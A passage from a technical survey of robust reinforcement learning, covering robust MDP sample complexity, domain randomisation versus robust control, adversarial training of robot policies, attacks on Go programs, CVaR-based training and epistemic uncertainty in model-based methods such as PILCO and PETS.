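$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + \alpha H(\pi) = \min_{q}\ \sum_{a} \pi(a)\big[r(a) - \alpha \log q(a)\big]$$

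where $q$ is any probability distribution over actions. Nature guesses what the agent will do, and the agent earns a bonus that is smaller for actions nature considered likely. Nature's best guess is $q = \pi$, which turns the average bonus into the entropy. An agent trained with an entropy bonus is therefore robust to a particular family of reward changes that punish predictability.

Two results from 2021 extend this link to whole MDPs. Derman, Geist and Mannor proved that regularising the policy is equivalent to guarding against uncertain rewards, and that guarding against uncertain transitions requires a penalty that also depends on the value function. Eysenbach and Levine proved that maximising reward plus entropy also maximises a lower bound on a robust objective, for certain disturbances to the rewards and the dynamics.

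The entropy bonus may not cover the disturbances the designer fears. With $\alpha = 1$ and the real mix of floors, it makes the robot choose the fast gait 60% of the time, the medium gait 37% and the slow gait 3%. The robot's average return on a slippery floor is about −4.8. The bonus spreads the choice over several gaits regardless of which one fails on slippery floors.

### How much data robustness needs

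A learner usually has to estimate the nominal model from samples. In theoretical work it often has a generative model, which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a simulator that returns a random next state for any requested state and action. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a robust policy takes more of these samples than an ordinary one. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and an allowed shortfall of $\varepsilon$ from the best achievable value, the requirements are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

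| Problem | Samples needed | Relative to ordinary learning if $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | 1 |
| Total variation, $\rho = 0.2$ | $SA/((1-\gamma)^2\rho\,\varepsilon^2)$ | 1/20 |
| Chi-squared, $\rho = 1$ | $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ | 100 |

With total variation sets, robust learning never needs more samples than ordinary learning, apart from the factors left out. One reason is that nature can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\rho$ at every step, whatever the agent does, which limits how much state values can differ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference can be nearly 100 in the ordinary problem, but at most about 5 when $\rho$ is 0.2. Smaller differences take fewer samples to estimate. With chi-squared sets, robust learning can need many more samples than ordinary learning, and the number keeps growing as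 the radius increases.

Needing fewer samples does not make the resulting policy better, because the shortfall $\varepsilon$ is measured in worst-case return. If the uncertainty set is so large that every policy has the same poor worst-case return, then every policy is optimal by this measure and no samples are needed to find one.

Learning from one sample at a time is also difficult because the robust value depends on the spread of outcomes, which can't be estimated from a single next state. Wang and Zhang therefore keep running averages of the next state's value and of its square for every state and action, and use them to calculate the standard deviation for the KL penalty. A second, slower process updates the value estimates. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, as in ordinary averaging.

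An agent without a generative model has to reach each state by its own actions. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) studies an agent that can explore only the nominal environment but must perform well in the worst environment nearby. In training, the agent may almost never visit the states that matter most in that worst environment. The paper's algorithm assumes the worst about how the environment may change, but is optimistic about anything it has too little data on, which leads it to explore.

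For chi-squared sets, the number of samples it needs matches the theoretical minimum up to logarithmic factors. For KL sets the guarantee is much weaker, because the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $e^{2H^2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. With ten steps, that factor is about $10^{87}$. Ghosh, Atia and Wang avoid total variation sets because rarely visited states are harder to handle with them. But total variation was the only distance in the earlier table that allowed for outcomes missing from the nominal model, so avoiding it makes exploration easier but gives up protection against those outcomes.

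With continuous states, such as positions and speeds, the agent has to approximate the value function, and repeated robust updates can then diverge. Li, Hu and colleagues note that one earlier guarantee required every model in the set to keep each outcome's probability below $1/\gamma$ times its nominal value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that permits an increase of about 1%, but in the gait example, slippery floors must be able to become three times as likely.

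Li, Hu and colleagues avoid this restriction by building the uncertainty set from a finite number of models, such as a simulator run with different wind conditions or levels of customer demand. Unlike domain randomisation, the method guards against the worst mixture of these models. Nature can pick a different mixture in each state, so an agent trained this way would refuse the two-step task. The number of samples needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, the best possible rate even for ordinary learning, although any error from approximating the value function remains.

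### Three ways to use the same data

A designer with some measurements of the real system can trust the best estimate, guard against the worst system that fits the data, or randomise over the systems that fit. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compared these options for linear systems:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

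The controller sets the input $u_t$ to keep the state $x_t$ near zero at low cost, despite random noise $w_t$. It doesn't know the matrices $A$ and $B$, so an engineer runs $N$ experiments with random inputs and fits the matrices to the results. The three methods then use the fit differently:

- Certainty equivalence computes the best controller for the estimate, as if it were exact.
- Robust control takes a confidence region around the estimate and minimises the largest regret in it. Regret is the extra cost compared with the best controller for each system.
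- Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over systems drawn uniformly from the same region.

Minimising worst-case regret is less cautious than maximising the worst return. The fast gait's largest regret is 15, on a slippery floor, and the slow gait's is 5, on a grippy floor. The medium gait has a regret of 2 on either floor, so it has the smallest worst-case regret, even though the slow gait has the best worst-case return.

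A one-dimensional example shows how a controller designed for the best estimate can fail. The true system is $x_{t+1} = 1.05\,x_t + u_t + w_t$, and the estimate of the first coefficient is 1.01, an error of 4%. Control effort is penalised heavily, so certainty equivalence gives a weak controller, $u_t = -0.0424\,x_t$. This multiplies deviations by about 0.97 per step on the estimated system, so they shrink, but by about 1.008 on the true system, so they grow without limit. As in Doyle's example, the controller is optimal for its model but has almost no margin. If the region contains the true value and lies between 0.3 and 1.8, robust control avoids this failure, because some controller stabilises every system in the region and any controller that fails to stabilise one of them has infinite regret.

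With plenty of data, the order changes. Fujinami and colleagues proved that the excess cost of all three methods falls in proportion to $1/N$, but with different constants:

| Method | Bound on excess cost for large $N$ |
|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | $\mathrm{tr}(M)/N$ |
| Domain randomisation | $\mathrm{tr}(M)/N$ |
| Robust control | $d\,\lVert M \rVert/N$ |

These bounds also leave out constants. The matrix $M$ combines how much an error in each parameter harms performance with how hard the parameter is to estimate, and $d$ is the number of parameters. The trace $\mathrm{tr}(M)$ adds up the contributions from all directions of error, while $d\,\lVert M \rVert$, in the bound for robust control, counts every direction as if it were the worst. The bounds match when all directions matter equally, but the one for robust control is 18 times as high when only one direction out of 18 matters.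 No method can improve on the trace in general. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that robust control really is less efficient, but have not proved it.

The theory favours robust control when data are scarce, because its bound can hold after far fewer experiments. The proof for domain randomisation requires even more experiments than the one for certainty equivalence, because Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out that the average cost over a wide region is low while the cost close to the true system is very high.

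In simulation, domain randomisation performed better than its proof guarantees. On a system with three state variables, domain randomisation and robust control both needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence to stabilise the system. As data accumulated, domain randomisation improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. On a simulated pendulum, which is nonlinear, domain randomisation again beat certainty equivalence when data were scarce, and later improved at the same rate. Robust control, which is hard to compute even for linear systems, was not tested on the pendulum.

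The analysis also implies that, at least for linear systems, the training range should match the confidence region, which shrinks as data accumulate. A fixed width would still add to the bound on excess cost however many experiments the engineer ran. This is consistent with Rizvi and Tomar's finding that wide ranges around a measured estimate lowered a pendulum's return.

The theorems assume that the real system is linear, so the confidence region very probably contains it. Fujinami and colleagues note that robustness to misspecification is a major reason domain randomisation succeeds in robotics, but they leave the misspecified case to future work.

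## Learned adversaries and tail-risk objectives

One way to approximate the worst case for large neural policies is to train a second network, the adversary, to make the agent fail. Another is to sample many environments and train the agent on those where it did worst.

### Training against an opponent

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) starts from the idea that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is like a force dragging on the robot's foot. An agent that withstands a wide range of forces should also cope with the wrong friction, even if the designer never varied friction in training.

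Their method, RARL, trains two policies. The protagonist $\pi$ performs the task, and the adversary $\nu$ applies forces of limited strength at points the designer chooses, such as a walking robot's feet. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's, so the two play a game:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a^{\pi}_t, a^{\nu}_t)\Big]$$

They take turns to learn:

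1. Hold the adversary fixed and improve the protagonist for several rounds.
2. Hold the protagonist fixed and improve the adversary for several rounds.
3. Repeat until neither changes much.

The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist that trains against a fixed opponent can overfit to that opponent's pushes. Some of the pushes it learned were subtle. On a simulated cart balancing a pole, when the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. Pushing the other way would have been less effective because the cart could have slowed down.

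With no disturbance, the best RARL policy earned a return of 5,444 on a simulated running robot, against 5,093 for ordinary training, and 5,854 on a two-legged walker, against 5,418. On three easier or similar tasks, the returns were within about 1%. RARL policies also kept more of their return when Pinto and colleagues changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction. All these tests were in simulation and compared RARL with training in a single environment, not with domain randomisation.

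### Adversaries that change actions

An adversary can also interfere with the agent's own actions. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, studied two versions, both governed by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

- With probability $\alpha$, the adversary's action replaces the agent's.
- The environment carries out a weighted average of the two actions, $(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar{a}$, where $\bar{a}$ is the adversary's.

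An adversary that replaces the agent's action with some probability acts like a sudden shove, while one whose action is averaged with the agent's acts like a constant pull, such as that of extra weight. The replacement version is equivalent to a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, and an exact form of the algorithm provably converges to the solution. In the averaging version, the best policy may have to act at random. The neural-network versions have no convergence guarantee.

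On most of the simulated robots tested, both versions outperformed ordinary training, even without disturbances. Better exploration may explain part of this benefit. On a hopping robot, the version that replaces actions beat ordinary training even when Tessler and colleagues switched off the random noise that such algorithms normally add to try out new behaviour.

The designer has to set only $\alpha$, but this limits what the adversary can represent. Suppose the robot with three gaits faces the usual mix of floors, and 10% of the time an adversary replaces its chosen gait with the slow one, which has the lowest average return. The fast gait then averages 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7 and the medium gait 7.25, so the robot still chooses the fast gait and scores −10 whenever it uses it on a slippery floor. The adversary can't change the floor, so training against it doesn't prepare the robot for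 a slippery one.

### Adversaries that change observations

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) considers an adversary that changes what the agent observes but not the true state of the environment. The adversary can shift each reading by a small amount, and the agent chooses its action from the shifted readings. For example, a car may be a metre from where its position sensor places it.

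They proved that the damage is limited if the policy responds similarly to similar observations:

$$\text{Loss} \le 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] R_{\max} \cdot \max_{s,\,\hat{s}}\ D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is any observation the adversary can substitute for the state $s$, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the two action distributions. The bound is very loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the factor in front is about 19,800, while the loss cannot exceed 100. But the formula does suggest a practical training method of penalising the policy for changing its actions when its observations change slightly.

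The table compares this smoothness penalty with ordinary training and with simple adversarial training, in which an attack altered the observations at half of the training steps. All the policies use PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Task | Training | Return without attack | With random noise | Under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
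| Hopper | Attacked observations | 174 | 141 | 42 |
| Hopper | Smoothness penalty | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Humanoid | Ordinary | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid | Attacked observations | 234 | 240 | 98 |
| Humanoid | Smoothness penalty | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

Random noise did little harm to the ordinary policies, so testing with noise alone would have made them look robust. Simple adversarial training was worse than no adversarial training.

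Even the scores under the strongest attack may overstate robustness, because a better attack could lower them. The next year, the same group built a better attack in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). For a fixed policy, finding the worst shifts is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker's actions are the shifts and its reward is the agent's loss. On two simulated robots, earlier attacks made the agent stop moving, while the learned attacker made it run the wrong way and earn a large negative return. The learned attacker also lowered the returns of policies trained with the smoothness penalty.

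Zhang and colleagues then alternated between training the agent and training the attacker, as in RARL, and found that a policy with memory could be more robust than one without. Memory can help because a sequence of altered readings may be inconsistent with how the robot has been moving, even when each reading looks normal on its own.

### How the game goes wrong

An adversary can be too strong for the agent to learn anything. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and can make the task impossible. This may have happened to the hopper trained on attacked observations. Its return without attack was 174 when the attacks came at half of the training steps and 6 when they came at every step. Tessler and colleagues' method did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole, possibly because the adversary was too strong or because they had tuned the settings on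 the hopping robot.

Even an adversary with a sensible force limit can learn faster than the protagonist. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), this leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. Some methods therefore adjust the adversary's strength during training. *LiRA* (2024) did this on a real walking robot over 160 episodes, about 80 minutes in total. It kept disturbances weak while the robot learned the basic dynamics and strengthened them later. The robot learned to keep its joints less stiff and to walk in the direction of a large push instead of resisting it.

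If the adversary is too weak, the agent learns the task but does not become robust. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, policies trained under attack at every step balanced a pole perfectly when undisturbed, scoring 1,000. Under a stronger attack than the one used in training, they scored 82, slightly below the 92 of ordinary policies. Policies trained with one version of the smoothness penalty still scored 1,000 under attack.

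A trained opponent is usually much harder to beat than a random one. In *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020), one simulated robot arm had to pick up a block while another interfered, sometimes by pushing the block off the table. Against a trained opponent, an arm with ordinary training succeeded about 30% of the time and one with adversarial training about 50%. Against an opponent that moved at random, the two training methods worked about equally well.

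The players can also cycle through the same choices. Suppose the robot has a fourth option, the spiked shoes from the earlier example, which earn 2 on grippy floors and 9 on slippery ones. The adversary chooses the floor, and each player in turn learns the best response to the other's current choice. If the robot starts with the fast gait, the adversary makes the floor slippery. The robot then switches to the spikes, the adversary switches to a grippy floor, and the robot returns to the fast gait. This repeats forever, and the robot never tries the medium gait.

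The robot can guarantee its highest average by choosing at random. If it uses the medium gait with probability 7/12 and the spikes with probability 5/12, it averages 5.5 on either floor. Training against a mixture of past opponents helps to break the cycle. For example, against an even mix of floors, the medium gait and the spikes both average 5.5, while the fast gait averages 0.

Training several adversaries at once also avoids depending on a single one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) keeps a group of adversaries and updates only the few that currently hurt the agent most. When the method updated all of them, the agent did poorly even against the worst adversary in its own training group.

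### Go programs that keep losing

An agent may beat every adversary it has trained against and still lose to a new one. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in Go. The game seems a favourable case for robustness because the best programs are far stronger than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and the programs already train against an opponent.

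Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. It lures the program into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. The adversary is otherwise a weak player that loses to human amateurs. Tseng and colleagues examined three defences:

- KataGo's developer added hand-written positions based on the attack to the program's training games.
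- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which the program learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved program.
- They trained a new program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original type was the cause.

They then trained new adversaries against each program. Search steps per move measure how far the program looks ahead, and more steps make it stronger:

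| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
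| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, the program gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Training this attack took 6% as much computing power as training the program, and training the new attack on the nine-round program took less than 5%.

After nine rounds the program still beat all the earlier adversaries in the series, so cycling was not the cause. The new attacks mostly used the same ring trick with a different arrangement of stones inside or around the ring. The differences hardly matter to a human player, but the program's defence did not carry over from one arrangement to the next.

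The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attack on the nine-round program almost stopped working when the program searched further ahead, whereas the original attack on the undefended program had remained effective. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks, which would require ways of finding them with less computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender.

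A robot could have similar weaknesses and rarely meet the conditions that expose them, because physical conditions such as a wet floor are not chosen to exploit it. But the Go results are a reason not to treat success against the training adversary as evidence of worst-case performance.

### The worst fraction of cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the average and the worst case. It is the average return over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of environments:

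$$\text{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\pi, \xi) \,\big|\, J(\pi, \xi) \le q_{\varepsilon}\big]$$

where $q_{\varepsilon}$ is the return that separates the worst fraction from the rest. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, this is the objective of domain randomisation, and as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0 it becomes the worst case.

For the robot with three gaits, slippery floors make up a tenth of all cases, so the worst fifth of cases for the fast and medium gaits is half slippery and half grippy. Over that fifth, the fast gait averages (−10 + 10)/2 = 0, the medium gait (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5 and the slow gait 5. The medium gait therefore has the highest CVaR, as it does for any $\varepsilon$ between 1/6 and 3/4. The slow gait is best below that range and the fast gait above it.

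CVaR is also the worst average that an adversary can cause by changing the environments' probabilities, if it can multiply each one by at most $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it can raise the share of slippery floors from 10% to 50%. Like the adversary in Blanchet and colleagues' method, this one acts only once, before the episode starts, and it cannot introduce environments missing from the training distribution, such as the carpet.

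Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, used this objective to train neural policies. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Draw 240 environments from the training distribution and run one episode in each.
2. Find the return that separates the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes from the rest.
3. Discard all the episodes above it.
4. Update the policy using only the remaining episodes.

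They trained a simulated hopping robot while varying its mass, friction, joint damping and inertia, and then tested it across a grid of these parameters:

| Training | Average return | Return at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Single model with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 |
| All sampled episodes ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| Worst half | 3,122 | 1,196 |
| Worst fifth | 3,097 | 1,833 |
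| Worst tenth | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| Worst twentieth | 2,889 | 2,633 |

Randomisation alone nearly doubled the average return. Training on the worst tenth then more than doubled the return at the 10th percentile and reduced the average by only 5%. The policy also handled a range of body masses even when trained with a fixed mass, though less well than when trained with varied masses.

EPOpt's main weakness is that it discards most of its data. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, only 24 of the 240 episodes contribute to each update. If individual episodes are equally noisy, the estimated gradient has about three times the standard error it would have with all 240. This may be why training on the worst 5% of episodes, or 12 per update, gave worse 10th-percentile performance than training on the worst 10%. The method also ranks individual episodes, so one with an unlucky start in an easy environment can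 be counted among the worst.

Discarding the best episodes early in training leaves the policy with few successes to learn from. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that learning was unstable when they used a small $\varepsilon$ from the start, so they trained on all episodes for the first 100 rounds and on only the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ for the next 100.

### Uncertainty sets for neural networks

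Some recent methods return to the KL uncertainty sets of the robust MDP and make them practical for neural networks. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adapts soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus, to these sets and learns from a fixed dataset without a simulator.

The dual form of the KL worst case requires the optimal Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for every state and action. It also requires the logarithm of an average over possible next states, but a dataset of continuous readings normally contains only one next state for each state and action. Cui and colleagues train one network to predict $\lambda$ for all states and actions, and a second, generative network to sample plausible next states. Predicting $\lambda$ took less than 2% of the training time of solving for it separately each time, with similar robustness.

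The gains over SAC varied widely. When the engine power of a simulated lunar lander changed by 20%, the robust policy averaged a return of 240, while every other method averaged below 180. With 30% less power, its return was 9.8 times SAC's, partly because SAC's was so low. On a simulated running robot with altered joint damping, the robust policy's return stayed above 6,300, while SAC's dropped below 5,950. Training took 2 to 2.6 times as long as SAC. An earlier robust method for fixed datasets took 5 to 23 times as long as the new one. The convergence proof covers only a finite number of actions, but the experiments used continuous ones.

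The designer still has to choose the radius $\rho$ of the uncertainty set. A small radius gives little protection, and a large one can make learning unstable or the policy too cautious. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small radius and adjust it according to how much robustness currently costs the agent. They show that the price in the dual form measures this cost:

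$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \rho} = -\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda^*]$$

Here $V$ is the policy's worst-case average return and $\lambda^*$ is the optimal multiplier. At the radius of 0.154 used earlier, $\lambda^*$ is about 3.7 for the medium gait, so increasing the radius by 0.01 lowers its worst-case average return by about 0.037. For the fast gait, $\lambda^*$ is four times as large because its returns on the two floors are four times as far apart. A large $\lambda^*$ therefore indicates that the current policy is fragile.

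After each round of training, the method updates the radius:

$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \rho + \eta\Big[2\kappa\,(\rho_{\text{target}} - \rho) - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda^*]\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets pulls the radius towards the designer's target, and the second holds it back while the agent is fragile. The designer sets the step size $\eta$ and the strength of the pull $\kappa$. Satheesh and colleagues report returns 24.1% higher on average than with fixed or simpler schedules, across several kinds of disturbance. If the second term never falls to zero, the radius settles below the target, so a designer who wants protection at the full target radius has to check the final radius. The second term is also largest when the radius is close to zero, so a weak pull may not be enough to start increasing the radius.

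### Comparisons on equal terms

Developers have tested most of these methods themselves, on different tasks and against different disturbances. *Robust Gymnasium* offers more than 60 shared tasks, but its main experiments do not show whether robust methods beat ordinary training, because the ordinary algorithms ran on a simulated running robot with noisy observations or actions, while the robust ones ran on other tasks with changes to the environment.

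The ordinary algorithms lost return quickly as the noise increased, especially when they had trained without it. Among the robust algorithms, one designed for changing dynamics did much worse when gravity, wind or the robot's shape varied. On door and lifting tasks, a method that generates extra training data was steadier than two others, including the alternating training from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper. In another test, a large language model chose how to distort a four-legged robot's observations, which reduced an ordinary policy's return more than random noise did.

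The EPOpt experiment comes closest to an equal comparison with domain randomisation, because it kept the algorithm, the environments and the number of episodes the same and changed only $\varepsilon$. Randomisation accounted for all of the gain in average return, and concentrating on bad cases improved the lowest returns. The experiment used one simulated robot, tested mostly on variations it had trained for.

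## What an agent does not know and how it is estimated

In domain randomisation and robust optimisation, the designer decides in advance what may vary by choosing parameter ranges, an uncertainty set or the strength of an adversary. An agent that uses a model learned from recorded data has to estimate where the model's predictions are likely to be wrong.

### Two coins

Suppose an agent has tossed one coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads, and has never seen a second coin tossed. Its best prediction for each is a 50% chance of heads. The uncertainty about the first coin is almost entirely aleatoric, which means it comes from the randomness of the toss and more data will not remove it. Part of the uncertainty about the second coin is epistemic, because the agent lacks data about that coin's bias.

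If every bias was equally likely before any tosses, a toss that lands heads raises the predicted chance of heads next time from 50% to 67% for the new coin, but only to 50.05% for the familiar one.

A controller should treat the two cases differently because random errors tend to cancel with repetition, while an error in the model recurs every time. In 100 tosses, the number of heads has a standard deviation of about 5 for the familiar coin and 29 for the new one, since the same unknown bias affects every toss. The controller may also benefit from testing the new coin before betting on it, whereas it would learn almost nothing from more tosses of the familiar coin.

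The distinction depends on what the model can observe. The earlier robot's foot slips on 5% of steps on a grippy floor and 60% on a slippery one, and a tenth of floors are slippery. A model with no friction reading and no memory learns that the foot slips at random on 10.5% of steps. It predicts five slips in a row with a probability of about 1 in 78,000, but the true probability is about 1 in 130 because slips cluster on slippery floors. More data of the same kind would not change the 10.5% estimate, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric, but a friction sensor or a memory of recent steps would remove much of it.

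### How a planner exploits a model

Model exploitation happens when an agent searches for high returns in a model that contains errors:

1. The agent fits a model to its data. The model overestimates the returns of some plans and underestimates others.
2. A planner uses the model to predict the return of many plans.
3. It selects the plan with the highest prediction, which favours plans that the model overestimates.
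4. The agent carries out the plan and earns less than predicted.

Suppose 100 plans all have a true return of 5, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The highest predicted return is then about 10 on average. With 1,000 plans it is about 11.5, so searching more plans increases the overestimate.

The search also tends to end where data are sparse, because errors are usually larger there. If another 100 plans stay close to the data and have errors of only 0.5, the highest prediction among them is about 6.3. The planner will nearly always choose one of the unfamiliar plans, although all 200 are equally good.

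If a plan fails in the real environment because the agent's model is wrong, the agent can use data from the failure to correct the model. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset, so it cannot correct its model this way.

### Three estimators

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel $k(x, x')$ specifies how closely the outcomes at two inputs are related, usually less the further apart they are. After some observations, the variance of the prediction at a new input $x_*$ is

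$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^{\top}\,(K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1}\, k_*$$

Here $K$ holds the kernel values between the observed inputs, $k_*$ holds those between the new input and the observed ones, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the noise variance. The first term is the uncertainty without data, and the second is how much the data reduce it. For example, suppose a standard kernel has an initial variance of 1, the noise variance is 0.01 and there is a single observation. The variance is then 0.01 at the observed input, 0.64 one length scale away (the distance over which the function typically changes) and almost 1 three length scales away.

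Once the kernel is fixed, this variance depends on where the data lie and not on the outcomes observed there. An unsuitable kernel can therefore give a small variance where the prediction is badly wrong. Common kernels assume smooth functions, but the force on a robot's foot changes abruptly when the foot touches the ground. Exact calculations are also slow on large datasets, because computing time grows with the cube of the number of observations.

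Neural networks handle abrupt changes and large datasets better. A probabilistic network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state, and is trained to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. The predicted variance can represent noise but does not measure a lack of data. An ensemble addresses this by using several such networks, trained from different random starting weights and often on different random resamples of the data. The networks make similar predictions where they have plenty of data and may differ elsewhere.

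In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) tested an ensemble on a problem much like the two coins. An agent could choose between two options, but its dataset covered only one, which gave a reward half the time. The networks' predictions differed from one another about ten times as much for the option missing from the data as for the one in it.

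Dropout can estimate epistemic uncertainty with only one network. It switches off a random selection of the network's units for each prediction, and the variation over repeated predictions is the estimate. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes two ways to estimate this uncertainty for a robot model, using either ten dropout predictions or five separate output layers on a shared network. Results with dropout depend on how the planner uses it. In *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an early dropout method called Deep PILCO failed every simulated task except balancing a pendulum. A newer method that combined dropout with simulating many possible futures earned almost five times Deep PILCO's return on a two-legged walker.

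### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance separates the two kinds of uncertainty in an ensemble. If network $b$ of $B$ predicts a mean $\mu_b$ and a variance $\sigma_b^2$, and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the means, the total variance is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b} \sigma_b^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b} (\mu_b - \bar{\mu})^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Suppose three models predict the return of the fast gait on a carpet that the data barely cover, and on a patchy floor that the robot has crossed thousands of times:

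| | Carpet: mean (variance) | Patchy floor: mean (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 (1) | 6 (15) |
| Model 2 | 7 (1) | 6 (16) |
| Model 3 | 1 (4) | 6 (17) |
| Average prediction | 6 | 6 |
| Aleatoric variance | 2 | 16 |
| Epistemic variance | 14 | 0 |
| Total variance | 16 | 16 |

The average prediction and total variance are the same on both surfaces. But a few crossings of the carpet would show which model is most accurate there, while more crossings of the patchy floor would hardly improve the prediction.

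### PILCO and PETS

*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) showed how much data a robot can save by accounting for model uncertainty. The method starts with random actions and fits a Gaussian process to the results. It then predicts a distribution of states at each future step, approximated as normal, and adjusts the policy to reduce the expected cost. The robot tries the new policy, adds the data and repeats the process.

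Deisenroth and Rasmussen's method learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of experience, at most a tenth of what any earlier method in their comparison needed. Learning to balance a simulated unicycle took about 20 trials, or 30 seconds of experience, after which the unicycle stayed upright in about 93% of 1,000 test runs.

Learning failed when the pole task was repeated in simulation using the Gaussian process's mean prediction but not its variance. The first data contained no states near the goal, so the planner treated essentially useless predictions there as certain.

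Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, extended the approach to neural networks. Their method, PETS, uses an ensemble of five probabilistic networks and plans afresh at every step:

1. Generate many candidate sequences of actions.
2. Simulate each sequence 20 times from the current state, using the different networks and drawing each next state at random from a network's prediction.
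3. Average the predicted reward over the 20 simulations, and generate new candidates similar to the best ones.
4. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence.

On four simulated tasks, PETS needed fewer than 100 trials to match the final performance of PPO, which learns without a model. On the running robot task, PPO needed 125 times as much data as PETS, and SAC needed 8 times as much. A Gaussian process method did slightly better than PETS on the simplest task, balancing a pole, but was too slow for the other three.

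Chua and colleagues then removed parts of the model. The full ensemble generally performed best, followed by a single probabilistic network, an ensemble without predicted variances, and a single network without them. Estimating epistemic uncertainty therefore helped, but modelling noise seems to have helped at least as much. A network's predicted variance could fall to zero or become extremely large on unfamiliar inputs, so Chua and colleagues kept it within the range found on the training data.

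### What averaging achieves

PILCO and PETS both choose the behaviour with the best expected result. This reduces model exploitation because an overestimate by one network has less effect on the average. In the example with 100 equally good plans, averaging five models with independent errors lowers the highest predicted return from about 10 to 7.2, closer to the true value of 5.

But averaging over uncertainty does not make an agent avoid it. Suppose only one of ten models predicts that the robot's next floor is slippery. As in domain randomisation with 10% slippery floors, the fast gait has the best average, so the robot uses it and risks a return of −10. If two of the ten models predict a slippery floor, the robot switches to the medium gait. To make the robot avoid uncertain situations, the designer must change the objective, for example by adding an uncertainty penalty.

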